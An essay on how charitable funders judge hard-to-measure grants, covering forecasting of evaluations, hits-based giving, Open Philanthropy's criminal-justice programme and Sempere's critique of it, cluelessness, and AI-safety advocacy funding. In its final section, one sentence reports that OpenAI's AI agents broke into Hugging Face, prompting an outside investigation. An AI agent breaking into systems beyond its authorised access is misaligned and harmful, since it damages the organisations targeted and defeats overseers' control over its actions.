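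Funders could cheaply run the missing comparison between staff forecasts and a model's. When staff recommend a grant and forecast its results, the funder would give a model the same write-up and questions, then score both sets of forecasts a few years later. Questions from older grants would be less useful, because the model's training data might already include the outcomes.

### Forecasting a later evaluation

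Some people in the effective-altruism movement have proposed forecasting the result of an evaluation instead of an event. Forecasters might be asked, "Five years after this campaign receives $500,000, how many healthy years will a panel of three evaluators, working for 200 hours, say that the grant gained?" The panel would have to consider the value of the law, the charity's share of the credit and what would have happened without the grant, so a single forecast would cover all the inputs that ordinary forecasts leave out.

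Testing forecasts could also be affordable. If an evaluation costs $30,000, evaluating 100 grants costs $3 million. A funder could instead collect forecasts for all 100 and evaluate ten at random for $300,000. Forecasters wouldn't know which ten, so they would have a reason to forecast every grant carefully.

Funders already make simple forecasts of this type. One of Prieto's examples gives a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. In January 2022 GiveWell forecast a 60% chance that, by April 2023, it would estimate a water-treatment programme to be at least 6 to 8 times as good as cash. When the date came, it didn't have enough new data to update its estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast.

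The most similar kind of forecasting with a track record is predicting whether a published study will hold up when other researchers repeat it. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) summarises four projects in which experts made such predictions. They were right 66% of the time on average in surveys and 73% in prediction markets, where people bet on the answer. However, these predictions were checked against new data from the repeated experiments, while a panel judging a grant's outcome would mostly be giving an opinion about existing data.

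The forecast can therefore be no better a guide to a grant's effects than the panel's verdict. If evaluators tend to believe what advocates tell them, good forecasters will learn to predict generous verdicts, and the funder will pay for forecasts that predict the verdicts accurately but overstate what the grants achieved.

Panels may also disagree with one another. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.2. If reviewers' errors are independent, the average scores of two panels of five such reviewers would correlate at about 0.56, and each panel would need 16 members to reach 0.8. Evaluators looking back at a finished campaign have more evidence than reviewers of a proposal, but they also have to judge what would have happened without the campaign. A funder could measure how much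 panels disagree by having two of them assess the same few grants without conferring.

### Is forecasting itself worth funding?

A forecast does good only if it changes someone's decision. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* lists three conditions for this: the question must bear on an important decision, the forecast must be accurate and trusted enough, and the decision-makers must be willing to use it. Its author knew of few examples that met all three.

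Suppose forecasts for a $5 million grant cost $50,000, and there is a 5% chance that they lead the funder to choose a project that does 30% more good. The expected gain is 5% × 30% × $5 million, equivalent to $75,000 of grants. If the chance is 1%, the gain is worth only $15,000, which is less than the forecasts cost. Accuracy scores don't help to determine which chance is closer to the truth.

In 2026 a forum post titled *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argued that effective-altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible result. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, contrasted this with the hundreds of millions of hens that now live outside cages.

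The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied, in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, that most of the institute's influence on governments and AI companies is confidential. One public example is a tournament in which forecasters predicted that AI models would soon master most existing tests. The chief executive says this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to request proposals for better tests. The chief executive also compares the institute to a think tank, whose benefits are similarly diffuse, and admits having hoped for far more impact.

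In the same discussion, Vivalt, who also works on a forecasting platform, suggested looking at large organisations that use forecasts and asking what share of their spending the forecasts inform and how much they change it. If forecasts had informed $10 billion of spending that was as valuable per dollar as the donors' other options, they would have needed to improve it by 1% to justify spending $100 million on forecasting. Nobody has published how much spending forecasts have informed or how much they have improved it. The critic's scepticism is reasonable while the evidence stays private, although the institute says it has shown details to its funders.

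Those funders have changed their approach. When Open Philanthropy set out plans for a forecasting programme in 2024, its main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions by getting more decision-makers to use forecasts and by supplying forecasts that could affect their choices. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, but still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund. Its notice gives no reason, so the closure isn't clear evidence that it judged the earlier grants a failure. An AI fund does, however, have to compare a forecasting project with other ways of spending the same money on the same problem.

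## Should funders support work whose value they cannot estimate well?

A forecasting platform or a campaign for a new law might be very valuable, but nobody can show this with much confidence before a funder has to decide whether to support it. Funders disagree about whether to fund such work, and about what should make them stop funding it.

### Betting on a few large successes

Funders who practice hits-based giving accept frequent failure because a few successes may produce most of the value. Holden Karnofsky explained the approach in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, which was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

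Karnofsky's evidence is mostly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research that helped start the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops that some people credit with saving more than a billion lives. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick seems to have been the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. These cases show that enormous successes happen, but not how often, and Karnofsky accepts that survivorship bias is possible. If a success returns 1,000 times its cost, a funder that succeeds once in 200 equal grants gets back five times what it spent, while one that succeeds once in 5,000 gets back a fifth. A forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, proposes a study to estimate the success rate and offers $1,500 to have it carried out.

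Karnofsky's principles don't require a funder to have strong evidence, defer to experts or avoid controversy, because such rules could exclude the greatest successes. He expects outsiders to see many of the resulting grants as overconfident and underinformed, and accepts some risk that these critics will be right. Staff consider how much good a project could do at best and how much harm it could do at worst, learn the field in depth and look for the best counterarguments.

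### Insisting on evidence

According to GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option*, most donors who use its list want charities that are both high-impact and high-confidence. GiveWell names a charity a top charity only if it expects the charity to do a lot of good per dollar and is fairly sure that it will.

One argument for this standard is that good feedback exposes bad projects. If families aren't using a charity's nets, a household survey can show it within months. But a think tank that influences nobody can keep publishing for ten years while its staff and funder believe a breakthrough is close.

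Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, used to think that policy work provided worse feedback than bed nets and lacked the enormous potential of the riskiest grants. He explains in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he changed his mind partly because of the funder's results in housing policy. In 2015 it began supporting a small movement for looser zoning rules. A group that grew out of this work, California YIMBY, later helped win a law that allows blocks of flats near frequent public transport and could lead to hundreds of thousands of new homes. This is good evidence that policy grants can succeed, but weak evidence of how often they do, because Berger chose the example after the law had passed.

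### Paying partly to learn

GiveWell is willing to take larger risks outside its list of top charities. It gave $15 million for alcohol-policy work to RESET Alcohol, a group of six organisations that had not yet chosen the four countries where it would mainly work. GiveWell estimated that the grant might do more good than further donations to the top charities, but it used the calculation mainly to organise and weigh the qualitative case. Alcohol kills about 2 million people a year in low- and middle-income countries, there is reasonably strong evidence that taxes reduce the harm, and donors spend little on the problem.

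A break-even calculation made the case easier to judge. GiveWell estimated that a five-year programme would be worth its cost if just one of the four countries raised its alcohol tax by an amount equal to 10% of the price of alcohol.

Staff also forecast what GiveWell would estimate the grant had achieved by July 2025, counting only its direct contributions to policy changes:

| Value compared with cash transfers | Probability |
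|---|---|
| Less than 1 time | 35% |
| 1 to 10 times | 20% |
| 10 to 20 times | 25% |
| More than 20 times | 20% |

If these bands average 0, 5, 15 and 30 times the value of cash, the expected value is about 11 times that of cash. GiveWell was mainly looking for grants worth at least 8 times cash, so this grant could be a reasonable bet despite a one-in-three chance of doing less good than cash.

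GiveWell also expected to learn whether to give tens of millions of dollars more to alcohol policy. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the results lead it to move $50 million to work that does 50% more good than the alternatives. The expected gain is equivalent to another $10 million of grants, or two-thirds of the original cost. But the information is valuable only if somebody collects and uses it. GiveWell has marked all 14 of its forecasts for the grant "unable to assess", because Open Philanthropy took over the follow-up. Open Philanthropy may have learned a great deal, but we can't tell from GiveWell's forecasts whether the grant was worth making.

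### The criminal-justice programme

Open Philanthropy made a large bet on criminal-justice reform. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* (2021) reports that its programme made more than $130 million in grants over six years to reduce imprisonment safely in the United States. Open Philanthropy then turned the programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million to spend over three and a half years.

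Staff could put rough numbers on some of this work. They valued a year of prison avoided at $50,000 and a year of jail avoided at $100,000, and wanted benefits of at least 100 times the cost after discounting for uncertainty and shared credit. At that bar, $130 million of grants had to prevent 260,000 years of imprisonment:

$130 million × 100 ÷ $50,000 = 260,000

This is equivalent to 26,000 fewer prisoners for ten years, or about 1.3% of the 2 million people in American prisons and jails.

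In 2019 the funder concluded that its bar should be closer to 1,000, because GiveWell had found many more good opportunities than expected. To meet that bar, the programme would have needed to cut the number of prisoners by 13% for ten years. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* reports rough estimates for 33 large grants in American policy and scientific research. All reached 100, but only eight reached 1,000. The estimates were probably too high, because staff usually made them for grants they already wanted to recommend.

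The funder still saw reasons to continue. One or two large successes could justify the whole portfolio, and the estimates might miss tipping points after which reform speeds up. It also expected to learn about policy work and build a track record that others could check. In a 2020 interview, Chloe Cockburn, who led the criminal-justice programme, said the programme's estimated return was about 250, compared with about 1,000 for GiveWell's charities. She thought the true figure was closer to 1,000, partly because avoiding a year of jail might be worth $250,000.

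When the funder announced the separation, it said one reason was the higher return on helping people in poor countries. It also praised the team for influencing the field, attracting other donors and contributing to some notable wins.

### Sempere's critique

Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, counted about $200 million of grants from 2013 to 2021 and argued that the funder should have recognised sooner that other work did more good. The critique compares four uses of money:

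| Use of money | Cost per healthy year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | $245 | $90 to $800 |
| Cash transfers to very poor people | $690 | $160 to $2,700 |
| A campaign against Rikers, a large New York jail | $837 | $200 to $19,000 |
| Reform of the whole American system | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 |

For the last row, Sempere imagined spending $2 billion to $20 billion for a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the number of prisoners by 25% to 75%. Success would bring the cut forward by 5 to 50 years. Sempere counted a year in prison as a loss of 0.2 to 6 healthy years.

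The first version gave an average of $76,000 per healthy year for this reform. Readers pointed out that Sempere had averaged the cost per healthy year across simulations, when dividing the average cost by the average benefit is a better guide to expected value. Correcting this lowered the figure to $8,160 without changing any input. The reform still costs 33 times as much per healthy year as the malaria charity, and the two ranges don't overlap.

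The main model leaves out the money that governments save on prisons and the cost of new crimes by released prisoners. Sempere calls these omissions among its weakest points, but including both would lower the cost per healthy year by only about 30%, which leaves most of the 33-fold gap. At the geometric midpoints of the ranges, each prison-year avoided gains the prisoner about 1.1 healthy years. Based on the figures in Sempere's appendix, the savings add about 0.6 and new crimes subtract up to 0.2. The appendix doesn't model a lasting rise in crime caused by lighter sentences, which could matter more.

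A bigger weakness is that the model describes a campaign 10 to 100 times as large as Open Philanthropy's programme. The Rikers estimate is a tenth of the one for reforming the whole system, and close to the figure for cash transfers. The programme's true cost per healthy year therefore depends heavily on which projects its grantees pursued. Neither the critique nor the funder's announcement includes an estimate of how many years of imprisonment the grants prevented.

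### How the funder and others replied

In a comment on *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, one reader recalled that a political compromise had looked close in 2014, when conservative groups were beginning to support reform, so a small push might have won a large change. But Congress passed only a limited bill, at the end of 2018. The reader added that states and cities had arguably made much more progress, and that it is very hard to know when to abandon a campaign that hasn't yet succeeded.

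Open Philanthropy defended its slow exit by saying that some grantees had turned down larger grants because they feared a sudden change of priorities would force them to dismiss staff. It added that good programme officers might not join a funder that often closed programmes. It also said that working with Cockburn had taught it lessons about policy grants that it used elsewhere, including how much a grant's success depends on the organisation's leaders.

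Sempere had been suspicious of an apparent jump in grants after the bar changed in 2019. The funder replied that it records a grant's full value in the year it is made, so three yearly payments of $3 million appear as $9 million in the first year. Actual spending had stayed at about $25 million a year. Sempere accepted the accounting but still wondered why the funder had made so many long commitments at that time.

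Other readers objected to the politics of some grantees. Color Of Change, for example, received $2.5 million for work on prosecutors and a film about criminal justice, but also campaigned on net neutrality and diversity in Hollywood. A member of the funder's grants team replied that a contract can restrict how a grantee uses the money. Another reader thought such restrictions achieve little, because a group can move its other money. If the group would have spent $1 million of its other money on prosecutors anyway, but now spends it elsewhere, a $2.5 million grant adds only $1.5 million to the work the funder wanted.

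Hits-based giving can justify starting the programme, since a small push seemed to have a chance of winning a large reform. The later spending is harder to justify, because by 2020 the funder's own estimate was about a quarter of its bar. By Sempere's count, the funder granted about $100 million after the 2019 change. At a return of 250, that money did as much good as $25 million would have done at the bar of 1,000. To justify the spending, the trust and lessons gained from a slow exit would have to be worth the other $75 million.

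Money from other donors could make up some of the difference. If Just Impact's work has a return of 250, its $50 million in seed money reaches a return of 1,000 only if it attracts another $150 million that would otherwise have achieved nothing. If the other donors' money would otherwise have done half as much good as Just Impact's work, Just Impact has to attract $300 million.

### Do numbers favour what is easy to measure?

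Some critics say that demanding numbers steers money towards whatever researchers can count. Open Philanthropy's estimates for jail reform, for instance, included the year a person loses in jail and the cost to the government. They left out the effects on families and later crime, as well as the slow work of building a movement, without which a reform may never reach a vote. Karnofsky worried that written explanations could create a similar bias, because staff may avoid a good grant that is hard to explain to outsiders.

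The opposite complaint is that charities call their work "too complex to estimate" to avoid an embarrassing answer. Charity Entrepreneurship has published estimates for road-safety campaigns, which are also complex. Even a crude comparison can raise useful doubts about a grant. One of the criminal-justice grants gave $10,000 to a foundation whose letters cost about $2.50 each, and Sempere points out that $2.50 is enough to deworm several children.

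A funder could test both complaints on its own grants. It could approve some hard-to-measure projects that narrowly miss its funding bar, then ask independent evaluators to compare them with measurable projects that narrowly clear it. If the hard-to-measure projects usually turned out better, that would support the charge of bias. The evaluators could test the other complaint by comparing grants that staff had exempted from estimates with similar grants that had estimates. Worse results among the exempt grants would suggest that complexity was hiding weak work. The evaluators would have to look for slow and indirect effects, or they would repeat the bias they were testing for.

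The 33 estimates from 2019 give some support to the second complaint. They came from people who favoured the grants, yet three-quarters of them fell short of the new bar. They can't show that the omitted effects were small, but an advocate who thinks those effects are large can at least work out how large they would have to be. For the criminal-justice programme to reach 1,000 instead of 250, the omitted effects would have to be worth three times as much as everything that staff had counted.

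### What if unforeseen effects matter most?

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the worry that an action's unforeseeable effects may outweigh the foreseeable ones. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This changes which children some of them conceive, and everything those children do is then partly a consequence of the help. Such effects needn't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel exactly. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero.

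Greaves thinks that this "simple" cluelessness doesn't prevent good decisions. We have no reason to expect better children if we help the old lady than if we walk past. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, and we can decide based on the foreseeable benefit to her.

"Complex" cluelessness is more serious. It arises when there are some reasons to expect an action's unforeseen effects to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation. Saving children may increase the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. The effects of a larger population could be greater than the benefit to the children themselves.

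Complex cluelessness therefore applies to direct work too. A campaign that persuades a government to buy nets saves children, as a net charity does, and raises the same questions about population. These questions matter little when a funder compares the campaign with the charity, because they apply to both, but they still matter when it compares nets with American prison reform.

Advocacy can add further uncertainty because new laws and political alliances may have effects for decades. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025) distinguishes effects that depend on countless small details from robust effects, which would occur under many conditions. Helping an old lady across the road leads to a particular child's birth only if thousands of other details also fall into place, whereas smoking causes cancer in many different kinds of people. Complex cluelessness usually arises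 when there are reasons to expect robust effects that could be good or bad. A new law seems more likely to have such effects than a few seconds' delay in traffic, but so does a bed-net campaign large enough to change population growth.

Friederich argues that the worry about cluelessness can be eased for attempts to do good in the near future, but that serious attempts to improve the distant future are prone to backfire. On this view, how far off the intended benefit is matters more than whether the work is direct. Cluelessness would be a weaker objection to a pesticide ban that should save lives within a few years than to an attempt to shape political institutions for centuries.

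### Should more AI safety money go to advocacy?

People in AI safety disagree about how much money should go to advocacy and grassroots groups, and the amount at stake may soon grow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Only part of that would go to AI safety.

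Supporters of advocacy argue that research reduces risk only if governments and companies use it, and that too few people work on getting them to do so. Some also want donors to back many grassroots groups with different politics, including groups that want to stop AI development, hoping to keep the issue from splitting along party lines as climate change did. They also argue that groups need money before a crash in the AI industry, so they are ready to act when the companies are weak.

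Coefficient Giving's account of its own work supports funding research and training. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger credits early grants for research centres and training with leaving the field better prepared to meet demand from companies and policymakers. More than 80% of the people trained by MATS, a programme it supported, went on to work in AI safety and security, though some would have done so anyway. Stan describes a more recent example. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A protest group could not have done that technical work, though outside investigators can't make a company follow their advice.

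Suppose governments have a 5% chance of adopting a set of safety measures. A campaign that raises the chance to 6% increases the expected value of the research behind them by 20%. If the campaign makes the measures a partisan issue and lowers the chance to 4%, it reduces that value by 20%. A funder who sees a 60% chance of the first outcome and a 40% chance of the second should expect a gain of only 4%.

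Better evidence on whether such campaigns help or harm could therefore matter more than a precise estimate of what success is worth. A funder could fund campaigns in randomly chosen districts, then survey voters from each party and interview legislators' staff, both there and in districts without campaigns. If support rose in one party and fell by as much in the other, the funder would have reason to change the message or spend the money on research instead.
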